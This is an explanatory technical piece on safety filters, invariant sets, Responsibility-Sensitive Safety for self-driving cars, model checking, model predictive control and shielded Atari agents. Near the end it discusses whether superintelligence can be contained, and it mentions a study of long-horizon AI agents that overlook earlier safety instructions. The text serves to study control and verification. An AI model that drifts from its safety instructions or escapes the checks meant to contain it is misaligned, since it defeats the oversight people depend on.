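Oh and his co-authors tested filters during learning on a simulated two-wheel-drive robot car. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to circle quickly inside a wall. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. One filter simulated up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy after each proposed action, and accepted the action only if the car came almost to a stop. The other used a neural network to estimate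 whether the state was safe. For comparison, they trained two learners without filters, one that lost all further reward after a violation and one that had a budget for violations.

The simulating filter had no violations in either task with any seed. The theory predicts this because the walls and pillars never moved and a stopped car stayed safe forever. The network-based filter had some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered learner. Both filtered learners eventually earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

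Some safety filters do not provide this guarantee. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested one on robots controlled by a model that takes in images and written instructions. Near moving hazards, the filter cut collisions from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%, which is a useful reduction but far from the guarantee that an invariant set provides. In a separate test with stationary hazards, the collision rate was 27.00%.

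### The cost of a set that is too small

Oh and co-authors prove that a learner using an ideal filter, which uses the whole kernel, can in the limit do as well as the best policy that is certain to be safe. With a filter built on a smaller set, the learner can do much worse.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. A simulated robot has to reach the end of a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy is to retreat into a pocket in the side wall. All three filters they compared use this policy but differ in when the retreat has to be possible.

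| Filter | When the retreat must work | Share of time the robot's own planner stayed in control | Reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup control barrier function | starting now | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | after one more 0.1-second step | 55.3% | no |
| gatekeeper | at some moment in the next 10 seconds | 87.5% | yes |

The first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, which kept it safe but stopped it from ever reaching the goal. The third searched for a later moment at which the robot could still retreat or arrive at the goal, so it let the robot hide once and then finish the trip. The figures are averages over only five trials, but the mechanism is clear enough. A state can be safe and still fail a test that checks only one escape at one time.

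The choice of backup manoeuvre matters for the same reason. A car that is too close to a fallen branch to stop may still have room to swerve. On a road with no free lane, a car's only safe option is to stop. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore checks several backups at once and accepts a state if any one of them would keep the system safe.

### The cost of finding the set

For their race-track car, Wang and his co-authors approximated the largest safe set on a grid of about 159 million points, covering five quantities (two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate). Halving the spacing in every direction would multiply the number of points by 32 and also require shorter time steps. The team put the practical limit at about six quantities on ordinary hardware, unless the problem has some special structure. The robot car in the learning experiment was well above that limit, with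 at least 40 sensor readings.

Unlike finding the largest safe set, checking a proposed one only requires reasoning about single steps or instants. If the system and the barrier function are polynomials, a computer can search for a way to write the required inequalities as sums of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, so finding such a form proves the inequalities for all states, without sampling. Wang and his co-authors warn that this approach also scales poorly as the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials grow.

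A neural network can represent a barrier function for much larger systems, but training it does not prove that its set is invariant. The violations under the network-based filter happened because its set was not invariant. Testing many states doesn't prove invariance either, because the boundary has infinitely many points and the system may reach an untested one where the condition fails. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives conditions for proving invariance. The networks it covers are made of flat pieces joined at creases, where the gradient is undefined, so it uses Nagumo's tangent cones there.

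For some systems, even writing down the state is difficult. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose safety filters for chatbots. In their example, a child asks for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests taking a bowl. The advice is harmless until the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave, so a filter should have changed the suggestion to a microwave-safe bowl. But the state includes what the child believes and intends, which the chatbot can't observe, and the set has to allow for what the child might do next. A filter designed for the worst any user might do would block most useful advice, and Bajcsy and Fisac leave open how pessimistic a filter should be.

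## How did driving rules remove the butterfly effect?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), set a minimum distance between each pair of road users and prescribe what a car must do when the gap falls below it. For example, a car that gets too close to the one ahead must brake, and the minimum distance is long enough for braking to prevent a collision. Checking the distance requires only present positions and speeds, but the safety guarantee holds indefinitely.

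RSS has three aims. Its rules should be *sound*, meaning that they agree with how people understand a driver's duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They should be *useful*, so that a car can obey them without holding up traffic. A rule against ever making other drivers adjust their speed would be careful enough, but a car that obeyed it could hardly ever change lanes in traffic. The rules should also be *efficiently verifiable*, so that engineers can prove that a car obeys them. Butterfly effects threaten this last aim because they would force engineers to search through long sequences of possible future events.

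Test driving is a poor substitute for a proof that a self-driving car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors estimate that an hour of human driving carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after a change to the planning software.

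### From no accidents to no blame

They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. No action on a motorway meets this definition, because a car with others in front, behind and on both sides cannot avoid a crash if they all steer into it. A rule against getting into that position would keep the car parked. The backward computation from the boat example would likewise classify almost every state on a public road as unrecoverable if it allowed other drivers to do anything physically possible.

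So they limited what the proof has to allow for. RSS formalizes five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give way when necessary, even if you have the right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) compares such rules to contracts. Each car must follow them, and the proof that it is safe can assume that the other cars follow them too. Shifting the requirement from safety to blame therefore provides the assumptions that the proof needs. The shift also suits manufacturers, who, Hasuo notes, currently can't tell which accidents they will be held responsible for.

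A car that obeys every rule can still be hit, so passengers get less protection than they might want. The fifth rule helps somewhat. When another car fails to respond to a dangerous situation, the RSS car must brake or swerve to avoid that car if it can do so without breaking a duty to a third car.

### The safe following distance

Two cars drive in a single lane and never reverse. The distance between them is *safe* if the rear car can avoid a collision even in the worst case, where the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, while the rear car accelerates for its whole response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. Otherwise the situation is *dangerous*, and the *proper response* is for the rear car to start braking within the response time, at the minimum rate or harder, and to keep braking while the danger lasts. If it stops, it must stay stopped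 until the distance is safe again.

The minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_min is the braking it guarantees and b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

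| Term | What it measures | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v_r ρ | distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it brakes | 20 m |
| ½aρ² | extra distance if it accelerates during that time | 1.5 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min | its braking distance from the higher speed, 23 m/s | 66.1 m |
| −v_f²/2b_max | the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | −25 m |
| d_min | minimum safe distance | 62.6 m |

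The subtraction assumes a limit on how quickly the front car can slow down. If the front car hits a fallen boulder and slows at 16 m/s², it stops in 12.5 m instead of 25 m. A rear car that was exactly 62.6 m behind and behaves as badly as the rules allow then hits the front car at 10 m/s.

One could avoid the assumption by letting b_max grow without limit. The last term then vanishes and the distance rises to 87.6 m, because the rear car must treat every car in front as if it were standing still. The rule would then hold however hard the front car brakes, but the lane would carry fewer cars. At 20 m/s, a lane of cars 4.5 m long carries about 1,070 an hour with gaps of 62.6 m, but about 780 with gaps of 87.6 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

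With reasonable values, the formula can give distances close to those drivers already learn. German drivers have a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose its braking value to roughly match this rule. With its figures (a response time of 0.6 s, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 and 8 m/s²), the formula gives about 48 m at 100 km/h, and the rule gives 50 m.

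### Why the rear car never hits the front car

The proof first deals with a single braking manoeuvre. It assumes that b_max is larger than b_min, so in the worst case the front car slows down faster. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. It is positive at the start, and the formula makes it large enough that the cars are still apart when they stop, so they can't collide in between.

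An induction then covers the whole drive, with episodes of any length in place of steps:

1. The rear car sets off only when the situation is not dangerous.
2. From a moment that is not dangerous, either the situation never becomes dangerous or there is a first moment when it does. In the former case there is no collision, because any collision must come after the distance has become unsafe.
3. In the latter case, the rear car makes its proper response until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. By the argument about a single manoeuvre, it hits nothing during this time.
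4. If it has stopped, it waits until the distance is safe before it drives on. Either way the situation is again not dangerous, and the argument returns to line 2.

The one-second rule in front of the wall had nothing equivalent to line 3. Under RSS, the car always has a manoeuvre it can finish, and the rule triggers that manoeuvre in time.

### Many cars at once

When several other cars are nearby, RSS lets a self-driving car check each one separately and calculate the highest acceleration it may use. If the limit is 1 m/s² for one car and −4 m/s² for another, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. Ten cars need ten checks, so RSS doesn't need a grid over all their joint states.

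This works only because the duties never conflict. Suppose the rules also required a car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. A car with a fast driver behind it and a braking car in front would then have to accelerate and brake at once. To resolve the conflict, engineers would have to consider all the cars together, which takes far more computation and a different kind of proof.

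Cars can also collide sideways, so RSS defines a safe lateral distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if they drift toward each other, they must stop drifting. A car closing in on another in its lane must brake. At junctions and merges, where two roads have different shapes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that proper responses could conflict, because going straight along one road may mean leaving the other. They changed the definitions there so that the responses again only limit how a car may move along its own route.

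RSS provably prevents collisions if every road user complies, which includes keeping to the assumed limits, such as never braking harder than b_max. This holds even when road users cannot see each other. When someone breaks the rules, however, limited visibility can make it unclear who is to blame. Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s when the one in front swerves around a stationary car at the last moment. The follower may be unable to swerve and may hit the stationary car. To be sure of stopping in time, it would have to stay 45 m back even if it could brake at 10 m/s², and drivers often keep much less distance than that. RSS therefore lets the follower assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that assumption is wrong, the driver who broke the rules is not in the collision, and neither of the cars that collide is clearly responsible.

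### What a computer could check

The original proofs were done by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the rules for a straight road precisely enough for a computer and found that none of the automatic verification tools they surveyed could express the problem. They also found faults in the rules. One rule, read literally, prevented a car that had stopped in a dangerous situation from ever moving forward again, although the proof only needs the car to wait until the distance is safe.

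The other main objection from Roohi and his co-authors was that the formula uses the cars' true current speeds, while a real car's readings are slightly out of date. They argue that cars using old readings in the same formula will crash. One answer is to make ρ cover the whole delay between the event and braking, including the time needed to detect the danger. The informal explanation of RSS suggests this reading, since it includes the time the rear car needs to detect that the front car is braking. If ρ covered only the time between detection and braking, the calculated distance would be too short.

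In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) modeled a controller that may choose any acceleration within its limits while the distance is safe, and must brake otherwise. They proved that no such controller causes a collision, whether the cars drive in the same direction or approach each other in one lane. When the cars approach each other, both have to brake. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, to check the proof by machine.

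For cars driving in the same direction, the proof rests on a condition that remains true throughout:

$$x_r+\frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\min}}\;\le\; x_f+\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

where x_r and x_f are the cars' positions. The left side is where the rear car would come to rest if it braked now, and the right side is where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as possible. The safe distance itself is not invariant, because the gap can fall below it while the rear car is still responding. The order of the two resting points is what the extra distance for the response time protects. The difference between the two sides plays the same role as the barrier function d − v²/2b for the car and the wall, with a wall that moves.

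Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance can't be any shorter. If the cars start even slightly closer together, some behaviour that the rules allow ends in a collision. They left the sideways case open because a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping first, and the arguments don't carry over easily.

They then tested controllers in simulation, using a monitor derived from the verified model. One faulty controller let the rear car accelerate for one time step after it should have begun to respond. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when a proper response would still have prevented a crash, but the controller carried on and the cars collided. Checking the controller against the verified rule identified the exact decision that caused the crash.

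### Brakes, ice and sensors

A proof about following distances is only as reliable as the figures it uses. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined these figures in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which then owned Mobileye and employed Weast, supported the project.

They found that the formula can fail if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The formula now gives a gap of 4.6 m. But the rear car gains 3.5 m on the front car during its response time and another 6.1 m before their speeds match, so it needs 9.6 m. With a smaller gap, it would hit the front car while both were still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the front car can brake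 harder. Koopman and his co-authors supply an additional formula for when the rear car can brake harder.

Road conditions are harder to deal with. Ice, slopes, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes all change how quickly a car can stop, and the two cars may grip the road differently. For cars travelling at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second, Koopman and colleagues calculate a minimum following distance of 40.5 m if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s²). If the rear car is on ice and the front car has an excellent surface, the distance is 727 m. Always allowing for the worst case would therefore be impractical on a dry road.

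Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many narrow ranges, such as a flat, dry motorway at about 55 mph, and to prove safety within each. The car then estimates which range it is in, and can switch early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. This makes shorter distances possible, but the guarantee holds only if the car has chosen the right range. If the road turns to ice halfway through an emergency stop, a proof for dry tarmac no longer applies.

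Sensors also make mistakes, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate sensing systems, based for instance on cameras, radar and laser ranging, that take a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp². The number c measures how far the systems' mistakes coincide, and is 1 if they are independent. With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, the bound is 6 in 10 billion, and engineers can test each system on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. However, if half of one system's mistakes coincide with another's, c is 50,000 and the bound rises to 3 in 100,000. The argument therefore depends on the claim that fog or heavy rain will not mislead two systems in the same way.

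### Junctions, merges and swerves

Each kind of traffic situation needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo considers a complete list of rules a distant goal and recommends using the existing ones in a safety filter in the meantime, with the proper response as its backup policy. In situations that no rule covers, the car relies only on its ordinary controller.

Later work extends the list. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) adds detailed rules for motorway merges, including backup plans for when other cars don't cooperate. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes an extension for a car that has to reach a particular spot on the hard shoulder. Under the original rules, the car would avoid hitting anything on the way but might never get there. The extension splits the trip into lane changes and a final stop, then works backwards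 from the stop to find what must be true before each stage.

A recurring weakness is that cars can get stuck. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) tested its own version of an RSS strategy at junctions without traffic lights, where the nearest car goes first. If four cars are equally far from the junction, none has priority and all may wait. This failure of liveness hurts nobody, but it counts against the aim of usefulness.

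Following distances can also be shorter if cars have more ways to avoid a collision. The minimum distance that Strauss and Mitsch proved applies to cars that can only brake. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) proves that cars that can also swerve can follow more closely at high speed. At low speed, they use the RSS distance.

### Use in standards

Researchers still use RSS. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations for testing, describes it as widely adopted but has to loosen its distances, because many situations count as unsafe under them even though a car could still physically escape. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that offload some driving functions to remote computers.

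The ideas in RSS also contributed to standard 2846, which IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, published that April and still lists as active. The working group reviewed RSS and rival models while drafting it, according to a status report by IEEE (2021). For a set of traffic situations, the standard lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider, such as how hard they can brake and how quickly they respond, but it does not prescribe the RSS formula. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors had hoped that regulators would set the values for such assumptions, but a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, gives developers methods for choosing them. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover sensing errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

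## How far ahead is far enough?

An invariant set can be hard to find, so engineers may prefer to look further ahead. This works for the car and the wall. The car has a top speed of 20 m/s and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it can stop from any speed within 20/5 = 4 seconds. If it can avoid the wall for the next 4 seconds, it can therefore avoid it forever.

This is because full braking always leaves the car at least as far from the wall as any other way of driving. If any way of driving can keep the car off the wall for 4 seconds, full braking can too, and by then the car has stopped. A 3-second check would be too short. A car that is 38 m from the wall at 20 m/s would pass it, because the car covers 37.5 m in 3 seconds of full braking. But it would still be moving at 5 m/s and would need another 2.5 m to stop, with only 0.5 m left.

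The check must also cover the 4 seconds after the next action, rather than the 4 seconds from now. Suppose the car is 58 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the next action is to hold that speed for a second. If the car then brakes fully for 3 seconds, it travels 57.5 m in total, so a check of the 4 seconds from now would allow the action. But after the first second the car is 38 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time. A 5-second check, which covers the action and the 4 seconds after it, would reject the action.

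In general, a look-ahead is long enough if it covers the longest time a system can be sure of surviving in an unrecoverable state. For the boat above the weir, that means looking three steps beyond the next action, because the backward computation removed states in three rounds. No fixed look-ahead is enough for the hall with infinitely many corridors. The same is true for a car without a top speed, because however long the look-ahead is, the car could be going too fast to stop within it.

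Somebody therefore has to know how far ahead to look, and finding that out may take the same computation that the look-ahead was meant to avoid. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robots. A long enough horizon keeps a robot safe, but in general nobody knows how long it must be, and planning that far ahead may take too much computing time.

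### Bounded model checking

Engineers who check computer chips and programs have the same problem with a finished design. In *bounded model checking*, they search for a run of at most k steps that breaks the specification. Let I describe the initial states, T the possible steps and P the states that meet the specification. The question is then whether any states s₀, …, s_k satisfy

$$I(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\dots\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\wedge\big(\neg P(s_0)\vee\dots\vee\neg P(s_k)\big)$$

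If a solver finds such states, the engineers have a concrete example of the fault. If it finds none, the design has no fault within k steps but may have one at step k + 1.

The search becomes a proof when k reaches the *completeness threshold*. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) describes this as a number large enough that, if the system can violate the specification, it can do so within that many steps. *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) notes that if the specification is a condition on single states, the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state is enough.

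Every finite system has such a number, but it may be enormous. A 30-bit counter that goes up by one each step and fails at its highest value takes about a billion steps to fail. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that the obvious upper bound on the threshold grows exponentially with the number of state bits. Another upper bound is the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, because the shortest route to a violation never visits a state twice. This bound can be far too high. If a system has 1,000 states and each leads directly to all the others, one step can reach any of them, but a run without repeats can last 999 steps.

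In software, reaching the threshold means following every loop to its end. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) describes this as often impractical.

### Induction over several steps

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, introduced a way to get an unbounded proof from short runs. Their method, *k-induction*, has two parts:

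1. P holds in the first k states of every run.
2. Whenever P holds in k states in a row, it also holds in the next one.

With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. A larger k makes the second part easier to prove, because the proof can assume more.

Suppose a program stores two numbers, x and y, which both start at 1. At each step the new x is the old y, and the new y is the old x + y, so y runs through 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The specification is that y never falls below 1. Ordinary induction can't prove this, because the state x = −5, y = 1 meets the specification but the next y is −4. The program never reaches that state, but the induction step has to cover every state that meets the specification.

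The proof works with k = 2. If y has the values y₀ and y₁ in two consecutive states, both at least 1, then x equals y₀ in the second state, so the next y is y₀ + y₁, which is at least 2. The first two values of y are 1 and 2, so the first part of the proof also holds. Therefore y is always at least 1.

An engineer could also have used ordinary induction with a stronger condition, "x and y are both at least 1". That condition describes an invariant set, and 2-induction doesn't require the engineer to think of it. When a proof attempt fails, a counterexample such as x = −5 can show what is missing, and *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* describes a method in which designers use counterexamples to choose new invariants.

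In some systems no k is enough. An unreachable state might meet the specification and lead back to itself any number of times before leading to a violation, so however many good states in a row the proof assumes, the next can still be bad. The usual remedy is to consider only runs that never repeat a state. For a finite system, some k is then always enough to decide whether the specification holds, though it may be as large as the longest such run.

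### Planning over a moving window

*Model predictive control* chooses actions by looking ahead. At each step, the controller measures the state and finds the best N-step plan that breaks no constraint. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan.

This can leave the controller with no allowed plan. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) simulates an object whose position and speed must both stay between −10 and 10. The controller can change the speed by at most 1 per step, so it needs ten steps to stop the object from full speed, but it plans only five steps ahead. The object starts at about 7.3 and moves towards the limit at full speed, so only full braking from the first step can stop it in time. The controller finds an allowed plan at each of the first five steps but brakes too gently, so at the sixth step no allowed plan exists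 and the simulation stops with an error.

The standard cure is to require every plan to end in an invariant set, which engineers call the *terminal set*. Lunardi and colleagues credit this result to Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*. It gives the controller *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if it has an allowed plan now, it will have one at every later step. The reason is the same as for a safety filter with a stored backup. If the current plan is u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, then after carrying out u₀ the controller can fall back on

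$$u_1,\;u_2,\;\dots,\;u_{N-1},\;u^*$$

where u* is an action that keeps the system in the terminal set. This plan may not be the best one, but it is allowed and again ends in the terminal set. With this requirement, Fink's controller brakes fully from the start and never runs out of plans.

The argument assumes that the predicted next state is the actual one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that disturbances, measurement errors, changing constraints and unfinished computations need further analysis. Fink's object starts at the edge of the set of states from which a plan exists, so a slight nudge could leave the controller without a plan.

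The window length needed depends on how much of the viability kernel the engineer knows. Fink notes that if the terminal set is the whole kernel, the controller can start from any state in the kernel, whatever the value of N. A single step is therefore enough for safety, and a longer window only improves the quality of the plans. If the engineer knows only that an object at rest can stay at rest, every plan has to end at a standstill. With a five-step window, Fink's object could then never go faster than 5, half the permitted speed. A ten-step window would remove that limit.

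Robots usually fall between these extremes. Engineers can approximate a large invariant set with a neural network, but Lunardi and colleagues warn that an approximation need not be invariant, even if it lies inside the kernel. From some states in it, every safe action may lead to a part of the kernel that the approximation left out. They therefore study sets with a weaker property, that the system can return within a limited number of steps after leaving. Their controllers require a plan to pass through the set at earlier points as well as at its end. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm, these controllers broke fewer constraints than existing methods and needed about as much computation.

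### Disasters just after the deadline

A specification with an end date can be met by a system that is about to fail. Suppose the only rule for an aeroplane is that it must not crash before 6 p.m. A flight that is over the middle of the ocean at 6 p.m. with fuel for one more minute obeys the rule. The rule needs a second clause about the final state, for instance that at 6 p.m. the aeroplane must be on the ground or have enough fuel to reach an airport. In symbols, with A for the allowed states and S for an invariant set within them, the specification should be

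$$s_t\in A\;\text{ for } t=0,\dots,T\quad\text{and}\quad s_T\in S$$

The first clause covers only the time up to T. With the second, safety remains possible for ever.

Without the second clause, good planning can make things worse. Fuel left over at 6 p.m. has no value under the rule, so a planner that saves money by carrying less fuel will aim to have almost none left. Moving the deadline later as the flight goes on helps only if the planner looks far enough ahead. A pilot who always looks one hour ahead notices the problem with an hour's fuel left, which is too late if the nearest airport is three hours away.

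### Looking ahead in Atari games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) tried a fixed look-ahead on AI agents that play Atari 2600 games. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. For example, the player's gun must not overheat in *Assault*, and the ball must hit at least one pin in *Bowling*. They then ran seven trained agents from 30 slightly different starting positions per game, and counted a property as satisfied only if all 30 runs were safe. The agents met this standard in 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. Four properties were satisfied by all the agents, and 24 by none.

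The team then gave two of the agents a shield that looked five steps ahead. Before each move, the shield used the game's emulator to search for safe continuations, then chose the action the agent ranked highest among those that started a safe continuation. If it found none, the agent took the action it would have taken without the shield.

With the shield, both agents satisfied every property the team called shallow, meaning that a violation always results from actions in the last ten frames. Overheating is a violation of this kind, because the player can avoid it by not firing in the frame just before. Missing the pins in *Bowling* is different, because the throw that causes the miss comes hundreds of frames earlier. By the time a five-step search can detect the miss, the ball is nearly at the end of the lane.

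With or without the shield, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for one agent, and 21 did for the other. The shield searched the game itself, so an inaccurate model can't explain these failures. Some of the properties require almost perfect play, such as bowling a strike every time, but a longer search would have taken a lot of computation in any case. With 18 possible actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps and about 10²⁵¹ of 200. The shield saved time by first testing whether the agent's own choices were safe, but its running time still grew exponentially with depth.

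*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) later tried to avoid this problem. It searches a learned model of the game over a short window and adds a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how much harm will occur after the window ends. The critic serves the same purpose as a terminal set, since it evaluates the state in which the search stops. But both the model and the critic are learned, so the method has bounds on the probability of predicting a violation correctly instead of a proof of safety. Classical shields, like the one for the water tank, need no window because designers solve the whole safety game in advance, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes.

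### When no look-ahead is enough

An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, which can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different combinations of values. A finite look-ahead would therefore be enough for any of its games, although it would be too long for anyone to carry out. For programs with unlimited memory, no general method exists for calculating how far ahead to look.

Suppose we had a method that takes any program and computes a number k, such that if the program ever does harm, it does so within k steps. We could then take any harmless program Q and build a new program that first runs Q and then, if Q finishes, does something harmful. We could compute k for the new program and simulate it for k steps. If it has done no harm by then, it never will, so Q never finishes. We could therefore use the method to determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that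 no method can do this, so no method can compute k either.

Even very small programs can need a very long look-ahead. Turing machines are idealized computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of instructions. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions one with five internal states that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting. If each machine did something harmful on halting, a look-ahead of a trillion steps would reveal the harm from the first machine but not from the second.

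Physical systems can have the same problem. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) shows how a single particle bouncing between mirrors in three dimensions could act as a Turing machine. The digits of the particle's position represent the symbols on the tape, and a finite number of curved mirrors shift and change those digits. The machine halts if and only if the particle enters a certain region, so no general method can tell whether the particle will ever get there, even from its exact starting position. A particle that hasn't reached the region after a million bounces may still reach it later.

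Moore called his examples somewhat contrived, and they require a position exact to unlimited digits. Physicists have since linked undecidable problems to a growing number of physical systems, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

### Does this make superintelligence uncontrollable?

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They imagine a control program that lets an AI run if and only if it will not harm humans. It would have to decide whether any given program will do harm on any given input, including a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and harms humans if that machine halts. Deciding this case would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it with certainty.

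*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objected that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers can predict what a program will do if it only prints a sentence and stops, and they have proved much larger programs correct. They could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

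Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that a superintelligence must be more general, because it has to deal with problems such as epidemics and poverty and takes the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that even these problems are not arbitrary, and that solving them does not require an AI to run whatever program it is given. It also concedes that a system predictable in principle may still be too complex to predict in practice.

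CSER has the stronger argument about what the theorem proves. Alfonseca and colleagues rule out a control program that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A cautious checker can still refuse any program it cannot prove safe, though it will also refuse some harmless ones. A shield does not need to predict what a program will do, because it checks each action the program proposes against an invariant set.

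Later proposals build on this freedom to choose the design. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. But they argue that developers can build aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved sound. They also want every such AI to be guaranteed to stop after finitely many steps, which removes the halting problem.

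*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring an AI to prove that each action it recommends is safe, even if nobody understands the AI. People would only have to check the proof, and no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false. But the proof is about a formal model of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that such models can describe physical, digital and social systems precisely. If a model leaves out something that matters, though, an action can be correctly proved safe in the model and still cause harm.

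## What happens when every step carries a small risk?

Some systems have no invariant set to stay in, because a rare event such as a broken mooring can always put them in danger. Engineers then have to argue with probabilities. Suppose a system that has been safe so far fails at its next step with probability ε. It survives one step with probability 1 − ε, two steps with probability (1 − ε)², and n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in n steps is therefore

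$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, this gives:

| Steps | Time | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 116 days | 99.995% |

Over a short run of n steps, each with a failure risk of ε, the chance of failure is almost exactly nε. After 1/ε steps it is about 63%, however small ε is. Cutting the risk per step to a tenth therefore makes the system last about ten times as long.

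### When failure is certain in the end

In practice the risk varies from step to step and depends on what has happened before. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a result for this case in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, a study of AI agents that overlook earlier safety instructions. Suppose a run that is still safe fails at step k with probability at least εₖ, whatever its history. If the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … is infinite, the system will eventually fail with probability one.

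The proof is short. Let Pₙ be the probability of getting through the first n steps safely.

1. To get through step k, a run must get through the first k − 1 steps and then not fail at step k. So Pₖ ≤ (1 − εₖ)Pₖ₋₁.
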